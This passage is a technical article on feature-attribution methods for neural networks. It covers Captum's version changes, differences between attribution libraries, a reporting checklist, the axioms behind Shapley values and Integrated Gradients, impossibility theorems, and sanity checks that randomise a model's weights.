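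Layer-wise relevance propagation needs a rule for every type of module in the network. Since version 0.6.0, Captum's implementation has also raised an error if the model reuses a module. Programmers often reuse ReLUs because they have no weights, but each use has its own activations and relevance. Defining a separate ReLU module for each use avoids the error.

Updates can also change the scores. According to a bug report on GitHub, a change to DeepLIFT between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 left some of its rules using only the first entry of the gradient tensor. An earlier update, version 0.4.0, reduced the default strength of LIME's lasso penalty from 1.0 to 0.01 because the old value often shrank all the scores to zero.

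The same version changed how KernelSHAP samples. Earlier versions drew copies of the input uniformly and then weighted them, but with many features the weights became too small for the computer to represent. With 100 features, a copy that keeps half of them has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. KernelSHAP now draws copies with probabilities that match the weights. Anyone who publishes Captum scores should therefore report the version along with the baseline and the number of steps or samples.

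### Releases from 2019 to 2026

Kokhlikyan and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) released Captum 0.0.1 on 3 September 2019 and the first full version, 0.1.0, on 9 October. Early releases added attribution methods, and later ones mostly added other kinds of tools.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | October 2019 | Saliency, input × gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, conductance, `NoiseTunnel` |
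| 0.2.0 | March 2020 | Ablation, occlusion, permutation, Shapley sampling, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM |
| 0.3.0 | November 2020 | LIME, KernelSHAP, and two measures of the quality of scores, infidelity and maximum sensitivity |
| 0.4.0 | July 2021 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, tests for concepts that the user defines, attacks that try to fool a model |
| 0.5.0 | March 2022 | Scores for the influence of single training examples |
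| 0.6.0 | December 2022 | Gates that learn which inputs a network can do without |
| 0.7.0 | December 2023 | Attribution of a language model's reply to parts of its prompt |
| 0.8.0 | March 2025 | More methods for training examples and for language models |
| 0.9.0 | April 2026 | Release without Captum Insights |

Meta AI developed Captum's code for layer-wise relevance propagation with the Technical University of Berlin (Meta AI, 2021).

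Captum Insights was an interactive viewer that showed attributions for sampled inputs in a web page or notebook. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum*, the post that launched the library, presented an early version that supported only Integrated Gradients. Later versions added other methods and could compare several models side by side. The developers retired the viewer after version 0.8.0, as they had announced in that version's release notes. Its code is still available under the 0.8.0 tag, but they no longer support it. Captum 0.9.0 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, so a project that depends on older versions of either has to use an earlier Captum release and its defaults.

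## Other libraries and differences between implementations

Libraries other than Captum serve other toolkits, specialise in one family of methods, or evaluate scores that another program has computed.

SHAP implements Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value methods and includes TreeSHAP, which quickly calculates exact Shapley values for tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees). iNNvestigate (for TensorFlow) and Zennit (for PyTorch) concentrate on methods that use the backward pass. Xplique, a toolbox for TensorFlow 2, combines attribution methods with metrics for judging them. Alibi and InterpretML cover several kinds of explanation besides attribution, while Quantus and OpenXAI are for evaluating explanations.

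| Library | Main purpose | Works with | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values | Tree ensembles, PyTorch, TensorFlow, any prediction function | TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP, versions based on DeepLIFT and gradients |
| iNNvestigate | Backward-pass methods | TensorFlow 2 | Saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) |
| Zennit | Research on LRP | PyTorch | LRP with a separate rule for each layer type, SmoothGrad, occlusion |
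| Alibi | Several kinds of explanation | Any prediction function, TensorFlow for some methods | Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, rules, counterfactual examples |
| InterpretML | Models that people can read directly | Mostly tabular data | Additive models, LIME, SHAP |
| Xplique | Attribution and its evaluation | TensorFlow 2, partly PyTorch | Attribution methods, metrics, explanations by concepts |
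| Quantus | Evaluation of scores | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity |
| OpenXAI | Benchmarking of methods | PyTorch | Data sets, trained models and metrics |

SHAP has frequent releases. Version 0.52.0 came out on 28 May 2026, less than three months after 0.51.0, according to SHAP's *Release notes*. Zennit's developers released version 1.0.0 in 2025, over two years after version 0.5.1, which Snyk's *zennit* page dates to February 2023. iNNvestigate has been much less active. Ecosyste.ms lists version 2.1.2, from October 2023, as the library's latest release and shows no commits or issue activity in the 90 days before August 2025. Version 2.1.2 added support for TensorFlow 2.14, so users of newer TensorFlow versions would need to test the library before relying on it.

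Some packages call other libraries to calculate attributions. *TorchEsegeta* (Chatterjee, Das and colleagues, 2021) combines methods from Captum, SHAP, LIME and others for use on medical images. If a paper names only such a package, readers can't be sure which code produced the scores.

### How one method name can cover different calculations

The description of a method usually leaves some choices to the programmer. In DeepLIFT, for example, the programmer can use the Rescale or RevealCancel rule, which give different scores on the "maximum" network. Captum supports only Rescale, so a library that also offers RevealCancel can return different "DeepLIFT" scores for the same model, input and baseline. The FAQ for the original DeepLIFT code includes a question about how the SHAP and DeepExplain implementations differ from it.

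LRP allows even more variation because each type of layer can have its own rule. In Zennit, a *composite* assigns rules to layers. One ready-made composite uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the gamma rule in convolutional layers. Another replaces the gamma rule with the *ZPlus* rule, which gives relevance only to positive contributions.

Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6 and −4, so its output is 2, and it has a relevance of 2 to pass back. The epsilon rule gives (6, −4), the gamma rule with γ = ¼ gives about (4.29, −2.29), and ZPlus gives (2, 0). All three pairs add up to 2, so you can't tell from the total which rule a program used.

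**Max pooling.** A max-pooling window with the values 4 and 3 outputs 4. If the output's relevance is also 4, an LRP implementation can assign all of it to the larger value, giving (4, 0), or divide it in proportion to the values, giving about (2.29, 1.71).

DeepLIFT compares an input with a baseline, and the largest value in a max-pooling block may be in a different position in each. If the block holds (0, 1) at the baseline and (4, 1) at the input, its output rises from 1 to 4. A program that uses the ordinary slope credits the first value with its full change of 4, although the output changed by only 3. Avoiding this error requires a special rule for pooling.

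Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale and shift the previous layer's output. After training, the scale and shift are fixed, so a program can merge them into the weights of a neighbouring layer without changing the network's output. Zennit components called canonizers do this temporarily before relevance propagation.

Merging a normalisation layer into the layer before it can reverse the scores. For example, suppose the first layer computes x₁ − x₂, and the normalisation layer multiplies the result by −1 and adds 5. At the input (3, 1), the output is 3. If a program passes the relevance of 3 unchanged through the normalisation layer and then applies ZPlus, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 0. After merging, the layer computes −x₁ + x₂ + 5, and ZPlus gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, assuming that the constant takes no share. The second result is more sensible, since increasing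 x₂ raises the output. Merging would make no difference if the epsilon rule were applied to both layers.

**Softmax.** Version 0.3.0 of tf-explain, another TensorFlow library, changed its "Vanilla Gradients" method to explain the raw scores instead of the softmax outputs. The developers listed this as a fix on the library's *Releases* page.

The two versions can differ in pattern as well as size. In the earlier classifier, the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0. If one pixel raises the cat logit by one unit per unit of its own value, and another lowers the dog logit at the same rate, the gradient of the cat logit is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. The gradient of the cat probability is about 0.22 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so the second pixel appears only on the probability map.

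Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which a user must remove before explaining the logits. Version 2.1.0 of iNNvestigate added a way to remove softmax or any similar function from the output.

**Baselines and samples.** Captum usually uses a baseline of zero by default, but its class for DeepLIFT with several baselines requires the user to supply them. The equivalent function in tangermeme, a library for models of DNA sequences, uses 20 shuffled copies of each sequence as baselines by default, according to its *deep lift shap* reference page. The shuffling preserves the count of each pair of adjacent letters.

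SHAP compares an input with background data, and it sometimes uses only a sample of the background data the user supplies. Since version 0.52.0, it has logged this at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. A user could therefore believe that the scores are based on the whole data set when they are based on a small part of it.

Attributions can also vary with the number of random samples. For GradientSHAP on the "either" network, the average of 5 draws has a standard deviation of 0.22 around the correct value of 0.5, while for 200 draws it is 0.035. Two libraries with different default sample counts can therefore give noticeably different attributions even if both implementations are correct.

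**Signs and colour channels.** Captum returns a separate score for each colour channel, so the user must combine each pixel's three scores into one before drawing a heatmap. Suppose the gradients for red, green and blue are (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) at pixel A and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) at pixel B.

- The largest magnitude, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B.
- The plain sum is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B.
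- The sum of the magnitudes is 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B.

A paper that reports only "the gradient" does not say which pixel should look brighter.

### Differences between versions of SHAP

Bug fixes and new defaults can change scores between versions of the same library. SHAP 0.47.1, released in March 2025, fixed incorrect Shapley values for inputs with missing data in some tree models. Version 0.52.0 made the GPU version of TreeSHAP send missing values down the same branches as the original model from XGBoost, a library for tree ensembles. It also fixed an offset in the GPU scores for models with several classes. Before these GPU fixes, scores could depend on the hardware used.

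Scripts written for older versions of SHAP may plot the wrong numbers without raising an error, because the output format has changed. Since version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, SHAP has returned a single array instead of a list for models with several outputs. Index 1 used to select the second class but now selects the second example.

### A test of DeepLIFT in Captum and tangermeme

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* gives a direct comparison with Captum, including code and numbers. It uses BPNet, a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts where a protein will bind. This copy of the network was trained on the protein GATA2. The network has two kinds of output: a total count of sequencing reads, and a profile of how the reads spread over 1,000 positions.

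The test sequence was random except for a strong GATA2 binding pattern, AGATAAG, in the middle. Both libraries used the same 20 shuffled baselines. They gave identical scores for the count output, and all the convergence deltas were smaller than 0.0000003. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent programs would be, because tangermeme's version is based on Captum's, according to its *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*.

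Captum's deltas were misleading in one common use. A DNA letter enters the network as four numbers, one 1 and three 0s, and users often correct the scores to account for one letter excluding the other three. With this correction, Captum reported deltas between −2.3 and −3.8, although the scores still matched tangermeme's. Captum computed the deltas after the correction, when completeness no longer applies to the scores, whereas tangermeme computes them before the correction.

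The profile output revealed a real error. To get one number to explain, the developer multiplied each of the 1,000 logits by its softmax probability and summed the products. The multiplication was in a custom layer that neither library recognised as nonlinear, so both used its ordinary slope. The two libraries again gave matching scores, but the deltas in tangermeme ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and only tangermeme issued a warning. After the developer registered the multiplication as a nonlinear operation, the deltas in tangermeme fell below 0.000001. Captum's deltas also fell close to zero once the operation was registered there, which required editing a dictionary in the library's own code.

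The error would have affected a biologist's conclusions. The faulty scores clearly highlighted GATAA, a weaker pattern, while the corrected scores showed almost nothing there. The network's predicted profile also had no clear peak for that sequence. A recognisable pattern in the scores therefore did not show that the calculation was correct.

The comparison covers one method and one model, so it cannot show how often libraries disagree. tangermeme's developer also has an interest in showing his library's advantages, though anyone can rerun the code. Captum's newer rules for multiplication and the softmax may prevent this error, but according to its *deep lift shap* reference page, the method still doesn't return the convergence delta unless the user asks for it.

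Hardware had a much smaller effect. On a GPU, the deltas for the count output rose to between 0.000005 and 0.0001, because the GPU adds numbers in a different order and rounds them differently. The deltas became negligible again with 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. By default, tangermeme warns about deltas above 0.001. According to its documentation, an unregistered layer usually produces deltas above 0.01, so users can normally distinguish this problem from rounding error.

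### What a paper needs to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attribution. They offer it to authors and reviewers as a suggestion, not as an agreed standard. It asks for:

1. the model, how it was trained, and the target output;
2. what counts as a feature, and any change made to the scores for display, such as taking absolute values;
3. the baseline, or the distribution that baselines come from;
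4. the value function, or the way the method alters inputs;
5. the path and number of steps, or the way the method samples groups of features;
6. the mathematical properties that the method does and doesn't satisfy;
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds;
8. the result of a test that randomises the model or its training data;
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
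10. the known weaknesses that apply to this use.

Another person needs items 1 to 5 and item 7 to repeat the calculation. The other items help readers judge whether the scores support the paper's claims. Sarpong and Commey add the propagation rule for methods that alter the backward pass, and the target layer for Grad-CAM and related methods.

However, no item covers the library's name or version. The SHAP and tf-explain changes show why both are necessary. For LRP and DeepLIFT, a paper should also report how the program treated pooling, normalisation and custom layers. Input preprocessing also matters, because it determines what a baseline of zero means.

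One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples omits two details that the checklist includes. The example describes Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps. Under the second item, it specifies only that the attribution is at the pixel level, not whether the scores keep their signs or how to combine the colour channels.

If two libraries still disagree, the procedure that Sarpong and Commey suggest for comparing methods is also useful. The user first checks that both programs explain the same target output and use the same features, then compares their baselines and value functions. The user then reruns each program with many more steps or samples to measure its approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks is evidence of a difference in the methods or the code.

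For Integrated Gradients, a sufficient description can fit into a few lines. For example:

> We computed Integrated Gradients in Captum 0.9.0 with PyTorch 2.3, using 32-bit numbers on a GPU. The model was ResNet-50 with the published weights and their standard preprocessing. We attributed the logit of the predicted class, using 200 Gauss–Legendre steps. The baseline was the same image with a Gaussian blur of 30 pixels, applied before preprocessing. We summed the signed scores over the three colour channels. The convergence delta was below 1 per cent of the change in output for every image.

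## What can be proved about attributions

A careful report lets others repeat a calculation, but it doesn't show that the method divides credit sensibly. Some researchers have tried to settle that question with proofs. They state properties, called *axioms*, that any reasonable attribution should have, and work out which methods satisfy all of them. Economists had already done this for dividing the cost of a shared project among its users. Other researchers have proved limits on what anyone can learn from the scores, even when the scores satisfy the axioms.

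### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | A method that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) | The gradient |
| Sensitivity | If the input differs from the baseline in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature's score is not zero | The gradient, which is zero where the output has saturated |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects F scores zero | RISE, which can give such a feature a positive score |
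| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Linearity | The scores for aF + bG are a times the scores for F plus b times the scores for G | Saliency, which gives F and −F the same map |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes F, and they have equal values and equal baseline values, their scores are equal | A path that moves one feature before the other |

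Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom "Sensitivity(b)", so "sensitivity" can mean either of two axioms in later papers.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness requires a baseline. Suppose the scores had to add up to F(x) itself. For a network that outputs 5 for every input, the scores would have to add up to 5, but each score must be zero because none of the features has any effect.

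Integrated Gradients satisfies all six axioms wherever its integral exists, and Shapley values with a single baseline also satisfy all six. But the scores for the "maximum" network are (2, 0) with Integrated Gradients and (1.5, 0.5) with Shapley values, so the axioms alone are not enough to choose between the two methods.

### What singles out the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that, for a fixed value function v, only one division of credit satisfies completeness, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. These axioms apply to v, not to F.

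The proof breaks any value function v into a weighted sum of simple functions, plus a constant that does not affect the scores. Each simple function equals 1 when every member of some group T is present, and 0 otherwise. For such a function, the dummy axiom gives features outside T a score of 0, while symmetry and completeness give each member of T an equal share of the 1. Linearity then fixes all the scores for v.

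The "maximum" network at (2, 1) outputs 2 with x₁ alone, 1 with x₂ alone and 2 with both. Its value function is therefore

2 × [x₁ present] + 1 × [x₂ present] − 1 × [both present].

The last piece costs each input ½. That leaves 2 − ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 − ½ = 0.5 for x₂.

The theorem gives no basis for choosing v. Under the conditional rule, for example, car insurance received a nonzero attribution even though the model ignores it. This doesn't violate Shapley's dummy axiom, because knowing the value of the insurance feature changes v.

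### What singles out Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar claim for their own method in 2017. Their argument had two parts, both of which turned out to be false as stated. The first was that path methods, which add up gradients along a route from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. For this they cited a theorem on cost sharing by the economist Eric Friedman. The second was that the only path method that preserves symmetry is the one that follows a straight line.

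Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, traced the first error to the difference between project costs and network outputs. Friedman assumed that a project's cost never falls when somebody demands more of it, and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature's value rises, so attributions have to allow negative scores, which also admits some odd methods.

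A path that overshoots the input can give a feature a negative score even if raising that feature never lowers the output. An example is F = x₁x₂, restricted to inputs of zero or more, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The path first raises x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ is still 0, which leaves the output unchanged. It then raises x₂ to 1, which increases the output by 2, and finally lowers x₁ to 1, which reduces the output by 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are therefore −1 and 2. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms.

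To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called *non-decreasing positivity*, which says that no score may be negative if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. When this axiom replaces implementation invariance, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are averages over *monotone* paths, along which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. This corrects the 2017 claim but still doesn't single out Integrated Gradients, because the Shapley value is also such an average, over all the paths that change one feature at a time.

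The symmetry claim failed because the axiom constrains two features only when they share both an input value and a baseline value. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, built a method that follows the straight line in those cases and another path elsewhere. They call their method artificial and see no reason to use it.

*Affine scale invariance* requires that the scores stay the same when someone converts a feature and its baseline value to different units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This prevents a path method from using differently shaped paths for different inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) proves that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

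Their other three results cover attribution methods in general, not only those with a single path. Each relies on a less common axiom.

- *Proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. This singles out Integrated Gradients together with completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity.
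- *Symmetric monotonicity*: if one model's slope for feature i is never greater than another model's slope for feature j, then i must not score more than j per unit of distance from the baseline. Completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom complete this set.
- A rule for products of powers, such as x₁²x₂, which divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. A continuity condition extends the rule to other smooth functions.

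The "either" network shows what the first two of these axioms require. Its output depends only on x₁ + x₂ and is 1 at the input (2, 1). Integrated Gradients attributes ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂, in proportion to their values. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each, because either input alone would have produced the full output.

Which split is better seems to depend on what the inputs represent. The proportional split seems right if they are dollars that two people put into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. If the inputs are two symptoms, either of which triggers an alarm, I expect most people would prefer equal credit.

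The rule for powers can be disputed in the same way. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs at 2 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a hundred times the credit of x₂, while the Shapley value gives them equal credit. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so equal credit is a fair answer for someone who asks how much of the output depends on each input being present, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call it naive.

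On networks with ReLUs, Integrated Gradients scores can also change abruptly when the input barely moves, as Lundstrom and colleagues prove. On the "maximum" network, the input (1.01, 1) gets (1.01, 0) and the input (1, 1.01) gets (0, 1.01). The Shapley values hardly change, from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). At exactly (1, 1), Integrated Gradients is undefined because the slopes don't exist anywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. A program still returns scores, but they can depend on how the function is written. If it takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, it gives (0, 1) for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and (1, 0) for the same function written as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

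### Why the scores may not answer the user's question

None of these axioms concerns what people do with the scores. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) start from that use and ask whether someone who sees only the scores can work out how the model behaves near the input.

Two functions of one feature show the difficulty:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 3ReLU(x − 2/3).

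The input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The function g rises to 4/3 at x = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1 between baseline and input, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But if the feature increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.9.

The theorem extends this to many features. It assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are, and that the class of models is moderately rich, which essentially means that a model's output can be changed far from the input without changing it nearby. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Someone can then pick any two kinds of behaviour near the input and adjust the rest of each model until the scores match.

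Here, "no better than random guessing" means having a quality of at most 1. The quality of a rule that takes the scores and outputs "rises" or "falls" is the sum of two numbers: its lowest probability of being right over all the models that rise, and its lowest over all the models that fall. A perfect rule has quality 2. Guessing "rises" with probability q, whatever the scores, is right with probability q on the first group and 1 − q on the second, so its quality is always 1. A rule given the same scores for f and g outputs "rises" with the same probability for both, so its quality cannot exceed 1 either.

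Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to tasks people use attributions for. One is *recourse*, advice on what to change to get a better outcome. If x is a loan applicant's income, f and g both give it a score of 1, although a higher income would help under f and hurt under g. Another is checking for spurious features. The function 1.5ReLU(x) − 1.5ReLU(x − 2/3) also scores 1, but small changes to x around x = 1 don't affect its output. And g − f scores 0, although at x = 1 its output falls by two units per unit increase in x.

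The theorem is that completeness and linearity don't support the inference, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The result is also a worst-case one, which proves that misleading networks exist but not that training often produces them. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly describes how each function changes in any neighbourhood too small to contain a bend.

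Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simple solution, which is to define exactly what you want to know and then run the model to find out. One extra run at x = 1.1 distinguishes f from g. More generally, if a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of the neighbourhood, n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 100, that is about 0.6 per cent. Rarer behaviour takes more runs. The user also has to choose a neighbourhood that makes sense for the data, and using a heatmap doesn't remove that need.

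*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem for offering no way forward, but overlooks this recommendation. The paper's own impossibility result needs only very simple functions with a single group of features that belong together. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), for example, scores of (½, ½) suggest that removing one input would halve the output, but removing it reduces the output to zero. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore scores groups of features rather than individual ones.

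If two features are nearly identical in the data, two training runs can produce equally accurate models, each relying mostly on a different one of the two. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model must then reverse the pair's order between runs, so a ranking that stays stable must either be wrong about one model or leave the pair unordered. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a theorem and proves it in four lines, and its code checks the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The paper uses "complete" to describe a ranking that orders every pair, not scores with the right sum.

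### Methods as approximations over different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear function to the model. They differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit it and in how they measure the error, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong.

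The gradient-based methods can be described as fitting a linear function to the model. The error is the squared difference between the model's gradient and the linear function's weights, averaged over a neighbourhood, and the weights that minimise it are the average gradient. The neighbourhood is just the input for the plain gradient, noisy copies of the input for SmoothGrad, and the straight line from the baseline to the input for Integrated Gradients, which then multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. LIME and KernelSHAP instead fit the linear function to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input.

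At x = 1, the function g has a gradient of −1. SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 gives about −0.86, because a few samples fall where g is rising. The average slope from 0 to 1 is +1. All three values are correct, but they measure the slope of g over different neighbourhoods.

Han and colleagues also prove that no method is best for every neighbourhood, so users have to choose one. The proof doesn't show which to choose, but it does suggest checking that a method at least exactly recovers the model when the model itself has the simple form that the method fits.

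### When the predictions stay the same but the scores change

A classifier's softmax output depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged.

A logit's attributions can change without any change in the model's predictions. If the cat logit is x₁ and the dog logit is x₂, adding 10x₃ to both leaves every prediction unchanged. But the gradient of the cat logit changes from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 10), so x₃ now appears to matter most. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also change, because both methods are linear and the scores for 10x₃ are added to the old ones. Implementation invariance does not prevent these changes, because the old and new logits are different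 functions.

Ordinary training depends only on the predicted probabilities, so it doesn't determine this shared part of the logits. Yet logit gradients often look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier implicitly models what the inputs of each class look like, and its gradients reflect that model. In their 2021 experiments, gradients became more informative when training brought the implicit model closer to the real data, and less informative when training pushed it away. If they are right, a clear outline of a cat may show what the network has learned about cats more than why it chose "cat" over "dog".

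For the second question, the difference between the two logits is a safer output to explain than a single logit, because the part they share cancels. This qualifies the usual advice to explain a logit rather than a probability.

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) add a constant to every input and adjust the first layer's biases to compensate, so the network's outputs stay the same. They argue that a reliable method's scores should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

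Suppose a network adds two pixels, x₁ + x₂, with black coded as 0 and white as 1. For a black pixel next to a white one, the input is (0, 1) and input × gradient gives (0, 1). Subtracting 1 from every pixel recodes black as −1 and white as 0, and a network that computes x₁ + x₂ + 2 then gives the same outputs as before. For the same two pixels, input × gradient now gives (−1, 0), so the only nonzero score has moved from the white pixel to the black one.

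Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero does the same. If the baseline remains black, now coded as −1, the scores stay at (0, 1). The failure therefore seems to lie in the baseline more than in the method. Zero used to mean black and now means white, so a baseline of zero compares the input with a different colour. Affine scale invariance accounts for this by converting the baseline along with the input. Input × gradient has no baseline setting to convert, so its scores always depend on where the coding puts zero.

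### Is it an error to credit a suppressor?

The drift in the first section's instrument example was a suppressor variable, a feature useful only for correcting another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) studies the smallest such case, in which one feature contains the class signal plus noise and a second contains only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear classifier subtracts some of the second feature to cancel the noise. If the two noises have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8.

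Most of the methods they analysed give the second feature a nonzero score. Haufe and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, list the methods that do this, including Shapley values under both value functions, LIME, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance. The list also includes pixel flipping, which tests attributions by removing features, so this kind of test can rate a method higher for crediting suppressors.

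Many methods satisfy axioms that force them to give the drift a nonzero score. In the instrument example, suppose the reading is 3, the drift is 2, the model adds them and the baseline is zero. Linearity means the two terms can be scored separately and the results added. By the dummy axiom, each term contributes only to its own feature's score, and by completeness that contribution equals the term's value. The scores must therefore be 3 for the reading and 2 for the drift, so a method that gives the drift zero violates at least one of the three axioms.

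Telling a suppressor from an ordinary predictor also requires information beyond the model, the input and the baseline, because all three can be identical in the two cases. The same function x₁ + x₂ could predict the total of two independent bills, and then x₂ would be informative by itself.

An alternative is to measure how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. The drift then gets zero, because the output equals the true quantity, which is unrelated to the drift. But this method also gives a nonzero attribution to car insurance, which the model in the earlier example did not use, because insurance always accompanies ownership.

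Haufe and colleagues count any nonzero score for a suppressor as a failure, but a score of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the model uses that feature to correct for drift.

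## Tests with randomised weights and slightly changed inputs

Proofs about an attribution method don't show how it behaves on the networks people train. Experimenters rarely know the correct scores for such a network, but they can test two expectations. First, the scores should change when random numbers replace the learned weights, because the network then computes something else. Second, the scores should stay much the same when the input and output change only slightly. Researchers disagree about what passing or failing these tests means.

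### Replacing the learned weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the first expectation on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their networks included Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion MNIST).

For the main test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", the researchers randomised the weights of Inception v3 block by block, in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they recomputed the attribution map for the same photograph and compared it with the original. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained, to see which layers each method depends on.

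In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, those maps cannot explain how the correctly trained network links images to labels.

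They used four measures of the similarity between two maps:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated;
- the rank correlation of the scores' magnitudes, which ignores their signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast;
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

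Pairs of unrelated random maps scored close to 0 on nearly all of these measures, so a clearly higher value indicates a real resemblance.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers were randomised. In a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable before and after full randomisation.

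Part of this result came from a bug in the 2018 code, which kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*. In their own run, the maps still stayed the same when only the last layer was randomised. The method therefore does fail the test for the last layer, but its maps depend on the early layers.

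Integrated Gradients and input × gradient gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after the weights in several blocks were randomised, and the magnitudes of the scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A four-pixel image shows how the magnitudes of the scores can stay similar after randomisation while the signed scores have an average correlation of zero. Suppose the pixels are (0, 0, 1, 1), the trained network's gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.9, −0.5) and the randomised network's gradient is (−0.3, 0.8, −0.6, 0.7). Input × gradient gives (0, 0, 0.9, −0.5) before randomisation and (0, 0, −0.6, 0.7) after. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, and the rank correlation is 0.78 for the magnitudes but −1 for the signed scores. Reversing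 the sign of every value in the random gradient would change the signed correlation to +1, so it averages zero over many random networks.

The choice of measure can also affect whether Grad-CAM passes. Measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing because its maps changed in other respects.

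"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared the maps that failed the test with randomised weights with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a classifier. The two looked strikingly alike. One reason is the structure of convolutional networks. In a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform area all nine are active or none is, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The pattern changes only near edges, so the map shows outlines even if the filter's weights are random, and a recognisable outline is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything.

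### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

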